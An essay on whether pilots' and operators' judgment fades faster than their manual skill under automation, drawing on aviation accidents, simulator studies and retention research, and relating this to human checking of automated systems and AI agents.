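# Why expert judgment may fade faster than hands-on skill under automation, and what that means for checking automated systems

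## What is left for the expert when a machine does the work?

Skill decay is the loss of a once-mastered ability over weeks to years without practice. Automation makes this a practical problem because organisations usually keep some of the people who used to do the task and expect them to watch the machine, check its work and step in when it fails. Airline pilots and process-plant operators have worked like this for decades, and many programmers now review code written by an AI system. All of them need skills that automation gives them few chances to practise.

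### An approach to Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was descending towards Schiphol airport with its autopilot flying and its autothrottle controlling engine thrust. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft had reached the final phase of the approach. The autopilot kept following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident, the autopilot could do this with the engines near idle only by raising the nose, and the aircraft lost speed. It crashed just short of the runway, killing four crew members and five passengers.

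Dekker noted in a human factors report on the crash that no warning light or failure flag signaled the altimeter's fault, and that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to the landing mode. But the crew knew of trouble with the left altimeter from earlier in the descent.

A pilot who flies an approach by hand, without any of these devices, has much more to do. Machines can now do most of that extra work.

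| What the pilot did | What does it now |
|---|---|
| Scanned the instruments and moved the controls to hold course, height and speed | The autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers |
| Worked out which control movement would bring the aircraft back to its path | The flight director computes the movement and displays it as a command |
| Kept track of the aircraft's position from radio beacons and a chart | The flight management computer tracks the position and shows it on a map display |
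| Worked out what came next, such as the next waypoint or the point to start down | The flight management computer follows a route that the crew entered before departure |
| Reset the navigation equipment at each waypoint, in the right order | The flight management computer resets it |
| Noticed a failing instrument or system and looked for the cause | An alerting system monitors for failures, identifies many of them and lists remedies |

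Standard procedure still has pilots follow the computer's work by checking its descent point with a rough calculation of their own and comparing each new course with the chart. In practice, they may not do this closely.

The work in the left-hand column draws on different abilities. *Hand-eye skill* is scanning instruments and moving controls in a continuous loop. Pilots also call this manual control, or handling. *Procedure recall* is remembering which discrete steps to take and in what order, such as when to lower the landing gear and which checklist follows. Researchers have used "procedural" for both, which causes a lot of confusion, because a pilot can handle the aircraft well and still forget a step.

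The remaining skills are mental. *State reconstruction* means working out from raw indications or records what condition a system is in and how it got there. Over Amsterdam, it would have meant putting together the low thrust, rising nose and falling speed, and concluding that the autothrottle had gone into its landing mode. *Prediction* means working out what the system should do next and what the operator will then have to do. In this case, the speed would keep falling, so somebody would have to push the thrust levers forward by hand. *Anomaly detection* means noticing that something does not fit what the system should be doing. This was hard at first because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, where a pilot expects the levers to be near idle for a while. *Diagnosis* means finding the cause of an anomaly by cross-checking independent evidence, here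 by comparing the left altimeter with the other height readings in the cockpit. The crew could notice an odd altimeter reading without working out how it would affect the engines.

Three of these abilities map roughly onto a scheme by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in the 1990s described situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. State reconstruction covers perceiving and understanding, and prediction is projecting. Anomaly detection has no level of its own. Pilots detect an anomaly when a reading differs from what their understanding and projection led them to expect, so a pilot with a poor grasp of the situation has few expectations to compare a reading with. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows at a given moment, however, rather than a lasting ability, so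 a pilot can lack awareness for ten minutes without having lost any of the skill needed to rebuild it.

### The claim

The claim is that when a machine does the work, an expert's judgment fades sooner than their hands-on skill. Audit, meaning human checking of an automated system's output or conduct during or after the work, depends on judgment, so it would be especially vulnerable.

"Judgment" here covers state reconstruction, prediction, anomaly detection and diagnosis. Economists often use the word differently. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates preference-setting, which is specifying goals and payoffs, from verification competence, which is the skill of evaluating output. It argues that only verification competence clearly erodes without practice. For example, a captain who can no longer identify a faulty altimeter still knows that the aircraft should land safely.

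Whether judgment fades sooner than hands-on skill is a question for experiment, and the best-known experiment tested Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator without their usual automation. It is easier to accept that auditing depends on judgment, at least for systems with no manual controls. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the work of supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps with little human direction. The overseer must track the agent's plan over several steps, keep in mind its goals, current state and earlier actions, and anticipate unintended outcomes. These tasks are forms of state reconstruction and prediction, and they require no hand-eye skill. This is a position paper, so it analyzes the job without measuring how well anyone does it, but the analysis seems right.

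### Bainbridge's argument

The reasoning behind the claim is much older than AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, whether or not a person would be good at it.

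The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call somebody more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Both skills need practice, which the operator no longer gets once the work is automated.

An experienced operator can change the level of a process with few adjustments and bring the output smoothly to its target, while a novice makes it swing back and forth. Manual skill fades without practice, above all the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore handle the plant like a novice when something breaks, which is when the plant needs better handling than usual. They will then have trouble telling whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

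Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they need to work out a new strategy when an unusual fault occurs. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. Operators do not retain classroom theory without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Strictly, this later problem is not skill decay, because the new operators would never have acquired the skills.

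She distinguished the operator's picture of the present moment from long-term knowledge. That picture is made up of conclusions, such as what the process is about to do and what will need doing about it, rather than a list of readings. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm does not have that time and has to act on very little information. Even a perfectly trained operator needs time to build the picture.

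Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless. The person monitoring has to know what correct behaviour is at each stage, and has to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. The Amsterdam approach fits that description well, because the autopilot's nose-up corrections kept the aircraft on the glideslope while its speed fell.

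A deeper problem for audit is that the person checking the computer has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them.

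A more reliable plant can therefore leave its operators less prepared. When a plant hardly ever fails, its staff get almost none of the experience in thinking about the process that constant alarms would give them.

Bainbridge's paper supports only part of the claim that judgment fades faster than hands-on skill. The paper is an argument based on observation and other people's studies, and it follows no group of operators through years of automation. Its contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators shows how much manual skill there is to lose, but not how fast it goes. Bainbridge describes both manual and cognitive skills deteriorating but does not say that judgment goes first, and if anything her description of the manual loss is more vivid. The ranking comes from other research, some of it older than her paper, and must be judged on that evidence.

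### Three ways to miss a fault

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three problems that might lead an expert to miss a machine's error: losing track of what is going on, leaning on the machine's verdict, and no longer having the skill. People tend to call the expert rusty, complacent, or asleep at the wheel as if these meant the same thing. Gan and Gan use the example of a team that maintains an important software service and relies on an automated checker for much of the detailed review. A member of that team might miss a faulty change because of any of the three problems.

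She may have been *out of the loop*, meaning she had lost track of the current situation because a machine had been handling it, whether or not her underlying skill was intact. The checker dealt with the last fifty changes, and she doesn't know what they did to the system. She is in the same position as the operator without the half hour, and this can happen within minutes. She would find the error if she had the records and an afternoon to study them.

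Or it may have been *automation bias*, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In that case, she knew the system well enough to find the error but did not look further because the checker had passed the change. An afternoon with the records would not help her if she saw no reason to open them.

An expert whose skill has decayed misses an error she would have recognised a few years ago, even though she has the time and the records and has no checker to rely on. She can regain that ability only through practice.

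Decay, deference to the machine, and being out of the loop are distinct in concept but hard to tell apart in data. A useful measure is *unaided detection*, the share of errors a person finds without the usual automated aid. Nobody can defer to the aid during such a test. But a person may still score low because they are out of the loop, unless the tester allows time to catch up, and a low score shows decay only if there is an earlier score or a comparable group to compare it with. The tester also needs to know the *retention interval*, the time between the last practice of a skill and the test of it. For people who work with automation, this can be much longer than the time since they last did the job. A pilot who flies every week may not have navigated by radio beacon for ten years, so the retention interval for that skill is ten years.

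One of these failures can also lead to another. *Task-unrelated thought*, or mind wandering, is thinking about something other than the task. A pilot whose thoughts drift while the computer navigates is out of the loop during that flight. If this becomes a habit, the pilot also misses years of the mental practice that comes from following the flight, and their skill could decay. Pilots who sense that they have lost skill then have more reason to defer to the machine. Each of these links is plausible, but counting missed faults will not show which of them was involved.

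The Amsterdam crash shows how hard it can be to tell why pilots fail to catch a problem with automation. The pilots may have lost track of what the autothrottle was doing, trusted it to hold the speed as it normally did, or lost the habit of watching the airspeed themselves after years of automated flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators also criticised the crew for neglecting or dismissing signs that they should have broken off the approach, which would fit any of these explanations.

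Experts can miss a fault even when they are in practice, attentive and wary of their equipment. On 23 May 2022 an Airbus A320 was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in heavy rain when a controller gave the crew the wrong air pressure for their altimeters, 1011 millibars instead of 1001. The error put the descent path 280 feet too low, and FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft came within 6 feet of the ground. The crew did not compare the figure with another source. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, notes in *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU operated by Airhub* (2024) that neither the airline's nor the manufacturer's procedures required them to. Even a well-practised, attentive crew that distrusted its instruments could have flown the same approach with the same wrong number.

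## What happened when airline pilots had to fly without the automation?

The best-known test of whether judgment fades before hands-on skill took place in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took away parts of the automation and graded how airline pilots performed without them. The study followed up a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost a good deal of the thinking that goes with it. Airline pilots do not stop flying, so the 2014 study tested whether years of flying with automation would have a similar effect.

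Sixteen pilots took part, seven captains and nine first officers, all flying 747-400s for American carriers at the time. They volunteered and were paid by the hour. On average they had 17,844 hours of flight time, including 623 in the previous year. They had spent 73% of their career hours in aircraft with a flight management computer and 89% in aircraft with a flight director.

Each pilot's visit lasted about five hours. The researchers set the flights at Memphis, where most of the pilots had never flown, so that few could rely on local knowledge. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and did whatever the participant delegated, but offered no advice and did not point out anything unusual. A real copilot would speak up, so the error rates are for one pilot thinking alone and are probably higher than an airline crew's.

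### Flying by hand

To test hand-eye skill apart from navigation, Casner and colleagues left the route in the flight management computer for this part of the study and changed only how the aircraft followed it. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another the pilot moved the control yoke by hand, following the flight director's commands, while the autothrottle controlled thrust. In the hardest condition the pilot flew on "raw data", meaning the basic instruments alone, and also worked the thrust levers.

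All the pilots flew the arrival in all three ways. They flew only by hand during the approach and the missed approach, in which a pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or letting the course needle reach the end of its scale. The table gives the number of assignments with errors.

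| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: line of the runway | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: descent path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
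| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The pilots rarely went off course. The few who strayed from the approach beams noticed quickly and broke off the landing at once. Neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference during the arrival and the approach.

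The pilots had the most trouble with speed. On the arrival, they missed more target speeds with the flight director and autothrottle on than on raw data. Casner and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the autothrottle works without the autopilot, or how well the pilots understood it in that mode. If so, some of the "handling" errors came from not knowing what the autothrottle was doing and had little to do with manual skill.

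The paper's table and text conflict over which condition produced the worst result. Pilots made errors on 12 of 32 speed assignments (38%) in one of the hand-flown missed approaches. The table lists these errors under raw data, meaning without the flight director, but the text reports significantly more speed errors with it. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a summary in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reprints the table and quotes the conflicting sentence without noting the conflict.

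The statistics can't show which column each count belongs in, because counts of 12 in 32 and 2 in 32 produce the paper's odds ratio of 9.0 and chi-square of 9.94 either way. But the table is probably right. On raw data, the pilots had to set the thrust by hand while the aircraft changed from descending to climbing, whereas in the other condition they had the autothrottle to help. Casner and colleagues also attribute the errors to a high tempo that overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control, which is easier to believe if they had no flight director. The paper calls the two conditions "manual control" and "raw data and manual control", so it would have been easy to swap them by accident.

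Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-eye skills as largely intact, with some "rustiness". That seems fair for course and altitude, but generous for speed, where the failure rate was 38% in the condition the pilots practised least.

### Navigating by radio beacon

For the navigation test, the pilots had to replace the flight management computer with VOR beacons, which are ground-based radio transmitters. So they had to track their own position and reset the equipment at each waypoint.

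The equipment itself gave little trouble. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it without difficulty, and nobody missed a speed assignment. The trouble came afterwards:

- Four pilots missed five of the 32 altitude assignments between them. They had read the lower altitude on the chart and said it aloud, but never descended to it. The average error was 4,686 feet.
- Four pilots (25%) did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
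- Seven pilots (44%) misplaced the missed approach point, which is where a pilot who cannot see the runway has to give up the landing.
- Three pilots (19%) went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six pilots (38%) flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach.

Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without making any of these errors.

The four pilots in the 25% are also counted in the 44%, because one early mistake put them in both rows. They failed to set the approach course and then passed at least two nautical miles east of the missed approach point. The other three pilots in the 44% announced that they had reached the point when they were at least three miles short of it or past it.

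Casner and colleagues argue that these pilots still knew how to work the beacon equipment, since nearly all of them tuned it and flew to the station. The serious errors came when pilots stopped looking at the chart, assessing their position and working out what had to happen next, which are failures of state reconstruction and prediction. This explanation fits the pilots who announced the missed approach point in the wrong place, because they were mistaken about where they were. It fits less well for the pilots who read out an altitude and did not descend to it. They knew what came next and failed to do it, which looks more like a lapse in procedure recall, or simply in attention.

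The contrast with handling is also smaller than the headline percentages suggest. Across all assignments, the pilots missed 34 of 336 (about 10%) when flying by hand on raw data and 27 of 160 (about 17%) when navigating by beacon. These totals mix easy and hard assignments, so they don't measure how far either skill had fallen, but they do show that the pilots made errors in both tests and still got most assignments right. The size of the errors is stronger evidence of a difference. Pilots who missed an altitude on a raw-data arrival were off by an average of 732 feet, compared with 4,686 feet in the navigation test.

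### Three broken instruments

The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly switching off the system that would normally warn about them, so the pilots had to notice the failures without its help. In one failure, the pilot's own altimeter lagged, and in another, the pilot's own heading indicator was skewed. In both cases, the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators still worked. In the third, a blockage in the air-pressure sensing system made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

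| What the pilots did | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 16 (100%) |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 (69%) | 10 (63%) | 15 (94%) |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 (81%) | 9 (56%) | 15 (94%) |
| Went off altitude, went off heading, or came close to a stall | 12 (75%) | 6 (38%) | 15 (94%) |

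Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, the best result in the study for any of the mental skills, though the test conditions may have inflated it. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, especially after a first failure. The altimeter error also set off an altitude alert once a pilot had strayed far enough, and the airspeed error set off a stall warning. The paper does not report when pilots spoke up, so some may have done so only after an alarm. The heading fault is a cleaner test because the paper mentions no alarm for it, and 15 of 16 pilots still noticed.

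Many of them then failed to follow up. With the altimeter fault, 12 pilots followed the bad reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. It is hard to call this automation bias, since they trusted a dial and disregarded the flight director's commands. All five pilots who did not cross-check went off altitude, as did seven of the 11 who cross-checked. Of the 16 pilots, 13 diagnosed the fault and 12 went off altitude, so at least nine must have done both. Those pilots either diagnosed the fault too late or didn't act on the diagnosis.

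The cross-checking figures may be a little low. The researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot mentioned the other instruments or turned their head towards them, so they could have missed quick glances. At least two pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault without any visible cross-check.

The heading fault was the hardest to diagnose, and only nine pilots managed it. Werfelman calls it the easiest in a summary article, apparently confusing it with the airspeed fault, but gives the correct success rate of 56% in the next sentence.

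In the airspeed test, 15 pilots cross-checked and 15 made the right diagnosis, yet 15 let the aircraft slow down until the stick shaker went off. This device shakes the control column to warn that the wing is close to stalling. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

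I would not put much weight on this event as a measure of diagnosis. 

The exercise tested how well pilots recovered from a near-stall at least as much as how well they worked out what was wrong, and Casner and colleagues leave open which of the two gave the pilots trouble.

Only part of the pilots' judgment failed: they still detected anomalies well, but did poorly at cross-checking and acting on the problem. Casner made the same distinction in an interview for Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), saying the pilots had "pretty good awareness of problems" but a poor process for troubleshooting them.

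### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. The method came from *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler's 2014 study of mind wandering among airline pilots.

The pilots spent 20% of their time thinking about things unrelated to the task when the autopilot flew, about 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. The share of time spent this way did not correlate significantly with their course, speed and altitude errors in any of these conditions.

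Navigation was different. The pilots' minds wandered less without the flight management computer (5% of the time, against 20% with it), but those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = .56). A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, here about 30%. For the false airspeed, mind wandering over the whole session correlated even more strongly with the number of stall warnings (r = .76, or about 58% of the variation).

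With only 16 people, both figures are very rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about .09 to .83 for the first and .42 to .91 for the second, so the link with navigation errors could be close to zero or very strong. The paper also reports no correlation for the altimeter and heading faults, so the .76 comes from only one of the three failures.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while the computer navigates stop following the flight and so lose the skill. That is a reasonable guess, but the study measured mind wandering on only one day in a simulator. A skilled pilot who was tired or bored that day would also have let their mind wander more and made more errors, so the correlations don't show whether the errors came from inattention or from decayed skill.

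### Was it decay?

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but John Hansman, who directed MIT's International Center for Air Transportation, told Inside Science that it was reasonable for this kind of work because realistic simulator studies are so expensive and difficult to run. Each pilot accounts for about six percentage points. In the study, 44% misplaced the missed approach point, but the rate among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. The sample is large enough to show that experienced airline pilots commonly make such errors when they lose the computer, but too small to rank one skill against another when the results differ by only two or three pilots.

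The main problem is that the study tested each pilot at only one point in their career, which a bigger sample would not have solved. Nobody knows how well these 16 pilots navigated by beacon 20 years earlier, and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated that way. Some loss of skill seems likely, because all 16 said they had had considerable training with beacons, and they had spent roughly a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. But they might have made some of the same mistakes even when their skills were at their best, if they had been tested at an unfamiliar airport with a copilot who wouldn't help.

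The case for decay is weaker still for the instrument failures. Seven pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine. If the skill had faded for lack of practice, this training should have helped. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training covers only a few familiar failures. A review of pilot training for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, CAA (2017), describes an earlier experiment by Casner's group that supports this. Pilots responded less well to abnormal events that came unexpectedly than to the same sort of events in the form they knew from tests. The NASA slides *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* list atrophied skills and general skills "never really acquired" as separate reasons why pilots fail to step in successfully. They also say that airlines practise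 each abnormal event with a single example, so pilots may never have had a general troubleshooting skill to lose.

Unequal practice also complicates the comparison between hands-on skill and judgment. Eleven of the 16 pilots (69%) at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. Only two (13%) did so with it off, and none practised navigating by beacon. The skill that held up best was therefore the one the pilots used most, so the gap may be due more to the amount of practice than to the kind of skill.

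Other studies show that handling also suffers when pilots rarely do it. The same year, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had 57 airline pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand on raw data. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains (25.9%) exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers (6.7%). The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month and the first officers 16.6. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice was not the only difference between the groups.

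*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested the idea on a larger group, comparing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Recent practice was a much better predictor of how well they flew by hand than total experience or time since flight school. The CAA review reports a similar finding from an earlier study of manual control.

How researchers recruit pilots may also matter. Haslbeck and colleagues had the airline schedule nearly all of their participants for the test because they thought volunteers tend to be more skilled pilots. Casner's pilots were all volunteers, which may partly explain why their handling looked so good.

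Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found poor handling among pilots of large and small airliners alike. 

Without an autothrottle, flight director or map, the 30 American airline pilots in the study averaged below the standard for an airline transport licence on all five manoeuvres. They did best on takeoffs, which normally involve some use of raw data, and worst on holding, which pilots almost never fly on raw data. Twelve of the pilots flew wide-body aircraft, so they made few takeoffs and landings. The other 18 flew smaller aircraft and made many more takeoffs and landings, but scored about the same.

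That ordering fits the idea that practice is what matters, though the two groups' similar scores count against it. Holding means flying a racetrack pattern around a fixed point, and without a map the pilot also has to work out where that point is. The lowest grade in Gillen's study may therefore reflect navigation skill as much as aircraft handling.

Casner's own data do not fully support the practice explanation either. None of the 16 pilots practised with beacons and only two ever practised on raw data, yet the group's raw-data flying was mostly sound. But pilots still practise using the controls when they fly by hand with the flight director on, whereas they may practise very little when they watch a computer navigate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same pilots equal practice in both kinds of skill, or equal time without it, and test them more than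 once.

Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, came closer to that design for one kind of skill. She tested people on flight-planning tasks five times, which gave her a starting score, and compared groups that relied on automation to different degrees. After a period without using the manual method, people took longer and found the work more demanding, and working with an automated aid did not maintain the skill. Volz concluded that calculation and estimation had degraded after nine weeks. Repeated tests are better evidence of decay than a single test, but planning a flight involves no hand-eye control, so the study cannot show whether judgment or hands-on skill fades first.

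## Do thinking skills fade faster than handling skills?

The 747 study tested airline pilots once, whereas retention researchers test people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Much of their work concerns "procedural" skill, and the results depend on which of the word's two meanings they use.

Psychologists who study memory call a skill "procedural" when people can do it without being able to explain how, like riding a bicycle. Hand-eye skill is procedural in that sense. In aviation, "procedural" usually refers to recalling procedures, such as the steps of an engine start or an emergency drill.

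In the 1971 experiment that the 747 study followed up, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that after four months without practice, people had forgotten individual steps of the procedures but could still control the aircraft. The phrase "procedural skills fade quickly" can therefore mislead readers who take it to mean physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, because those are the kind that lasted in the experiment.

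The result also narrows the claim that judgment fades first. Researchers often classify remembering which switch comes next as a "cognitive" skill, but it isn't part of judgment. A pilot can forget the order of a checklist and still understand what the aircraft is doing. Since remembered procedures are fragile too, we can say at most that judgment fades faster than hand-eye skill, not that it fades faster than everything else.

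### Steering and button-pressing

Sitterley and Berge (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, tested both kinds of skill in the same people. They worked at Boeing under contract to NASA, which needed to know what astronauts would forget on missions lasting months. They trained 45 Boeing engineers and scientists, most of whom had never flown, to steer a simulated spacecraft from the launch pad into orbit, a flight of just under seven minutes. The trainees compared their altitude, climb rate and other readings with a card listing the correct values for every 30 seconds, and corrected the flight path with a hand controller.

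During the flight, a warning light showed that the attitude indicator, which shows which way the craft is pointing, had failed. The trainee handed the steering to the autopilot, pressed a button to check the system, read one of three values on a meter and used it to choose the next button. The hardest version of the procedure required four such choices. Because the autopilot was steering, the researchers could time the procedure separately.

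The trainees practised until they met a set standard, which took an average of 34 flights and 187 runs through the procedure. Five groups of five people then stayed away for one, two, three, four or six months.

They could still steer acceptably after about two months. After longer breaks, their errors were up to 1.7 times as large as at the end of training on the least affected measure, and up to 3.1 times as large on the most affected, altitude on reaching orbit. The three-month group missed the target altitude by an average of 868 feet at the end of training and about 2,700 feet after the break.

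Performance on the procedure declined sooner. After one month, people took about five times as long to complete it, which Sitterley and Berge considered unacceptable. After four months, they took 17 times as long.

These multiples exaggerate the contrast. One set compares seconds and the other compares feet and degrees. After 187 runs, the trainees were pressing the buttons almost without pausing, so even a short hesitation multiplied their time. They also made no errors in the procedure after one month, only after two. Once the flight had started, they could consult a flow diagram of the procedure in the cockpit, so some of the slow ones may have been reading it. That kind of delay could kill an astronaut, but it would matter little to somebody reviewing a machine's work afterward.

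Sitterley and Berge also timed the parts of the procedure separately. After three months, people took about 1.8 seconds to respond to the warning light, compared with about one second at the end of training. Choosing what to do after reading the meter slowed much more. It took four to seven times as long in the first three months, and averaged 11.7 seconds after four months, up from less than a second. For the first three months, the time needed to remember the next step in a fixed order fell in between. The greater slowdown in steps that needed more thought is this study's best support for the claim. But the trainees were matching a meter reading to a rule they had learned, not diagnosing a fault as the 747 pilots did.

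The steering results are less clear than the headline finding. On two of the four measures, the six-month group steered about as well as at the end of training. Sitterley and Berge suspected that these people had forgotten how to use all the displays together and were following the commanded altitude and climb rate while neglecting the rest. If so, they had lost some of their understanding of the task rather than their skill with the controller. Each group also had only five people, so it is hard to know how reliable the apparent turning point at three months is.

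### What private pilots lost in two years

Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, followed 42 employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration who had just earned private pilot licences. Of these, 21 were still available for the last check. One check pilot flew with them in a Cessna 172, the type of aircraft they had trained in, and marked each item, such as airspeed or heading, as within tolerance or in error.

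Their error rate rose from about 9% at certification to 38% after 16 months and 42% after 24. The table shows some of the tasks on which their performance declined most and least.

| Flight task | Correct at certification | Correct after 24 months | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-turns across a road | 88% | 41% | 47 |
| Climb at a set rate, on instruments | 84% | 38% | 46 |
| Flight at minimum controllable airspeed | 83% | 39% | 44 |
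| Landing at a field without a control tower | 94% | 51% | 43 |
| Turns about a point on the ground | 83% | 41% | 42 |
| Steep turns | 79% | 38% | 41 |
| Radio communications | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| Forced landing | 95% | 76% | 19 |
| Engine failure in flight | 92% | 77% | 15 |
| Straight and level flight | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| Engine check before takeoff | 100% | 94% | 6 |

This ranking doesn't fit the idea that judgment fades first. The tasks at the top of the table are mostly manoeuvres in which the pilot holds a speed, height or path by hand. Engine failures and forced landings are near the bottom, and these require the pilot to work out what has gone wrong or where to land.

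Even so, when Childs and colleagues reviewed the errors after the checks, they concluded that pilots most needed help with cognitive skills. On the 24-month check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70% used the wrong entry procedure for at least one stall manoeuvre. The radio finding is weak evidence, because the check included about three hours of tasks and a pilot could easily miss one call. Using the wrong entry procedure is a failure to recall a procedure, and the 1971 experiment had already shown that this kind of recall is fragile.

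Their interpretation could still be partly right. To fly a neat circle around a point on the ground, a pilot has to anticipate how the wind will push the aircraft and change the bank angle in time. Pilots will drift off the circle if they no longer think ahead or if their hands have become clumsy, and the check pilot would give the same mark in either case.

The ranking is even harder to interpret because the pilots had practiced some tasks more than others. Over the first 16 months, they had performed the tasks where performance fell most on about 30% of their flights, and those where it fell least on about 70%. They had also rated the tasks with the largest declines as harder to begin with. Performance on the engine check held up because it came with a checklist, and a pilot who remembered to use it was unlikely to make a mistake. Most of the pilots had also taken about 15 hours of training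 in twin-engine aircraft, which normally includes practice with engine failures.

Recent training made a large difference. One group took about 40 hours of instrument training before the eight-month check, and its error rate rose by only 5.8 percentage points, compared with 26.6 points among pilots who had no further training. After the first group had finished most of its training, its error rate rose by 21.5 points in the next eight months. Childs and colleagues found that the instrument training had also helped with tasks it did not cover, such as short-field landings.

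The pilots' book knowledge faded as well. In the group without further training, the average score on a written test fell from 90% to 76% within eight months. But across all the pilots, written scores had no significant correlation with errors in the air (r = −.29). A pilot could still know the theory and fly badly, so a written test would not have shown who needed help.

### Pooling the experiments

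*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of many studies on a common scale. It includes studies that tested adults at the end of training and again after a period without practice, but excludes any in which people mentally rehearsed the task in between. After 11 outliers were dropped, 178 independent results remained.

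They expressed each result as *d*, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

*d* = (average after the break − average at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average. Suppose trainees average 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 70 after a break. Then *d* is −1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break would have ranked below about 84% of the group at the end of training. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

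Arthur and colleagues report in their abstract that the loss grew from *d* = −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year. Their results table gives the second figure as −1.28, based on only three of the 178 results. Half of the results come from tests one to seven days after training, when the average loss was already about 1.0.

The losses in between are uneven, averaging about 1.5 in the second week and only 0.65 between one and three months. People do not recover a skill by waiting, so the unevenness must come largely from the different tasks researchers used at each interval.

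The paper also incorrectly states that after a year the average participant performed at "less than 92%" of their earlier level. The paper's *d* of −1.4 means that the average participant had fallen below about 92% of the scores at the end of training. It does not measure what share of their skill they had kept, since people could rank that low after losing a little or a lot, depending on how closely bunched the scores were.

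The comparisons between kinds of task bear more directly on the claim. In this table, a larger negative number means a greater loss.

| Kind of task or measure | Number of results | Average loss (*d*) |
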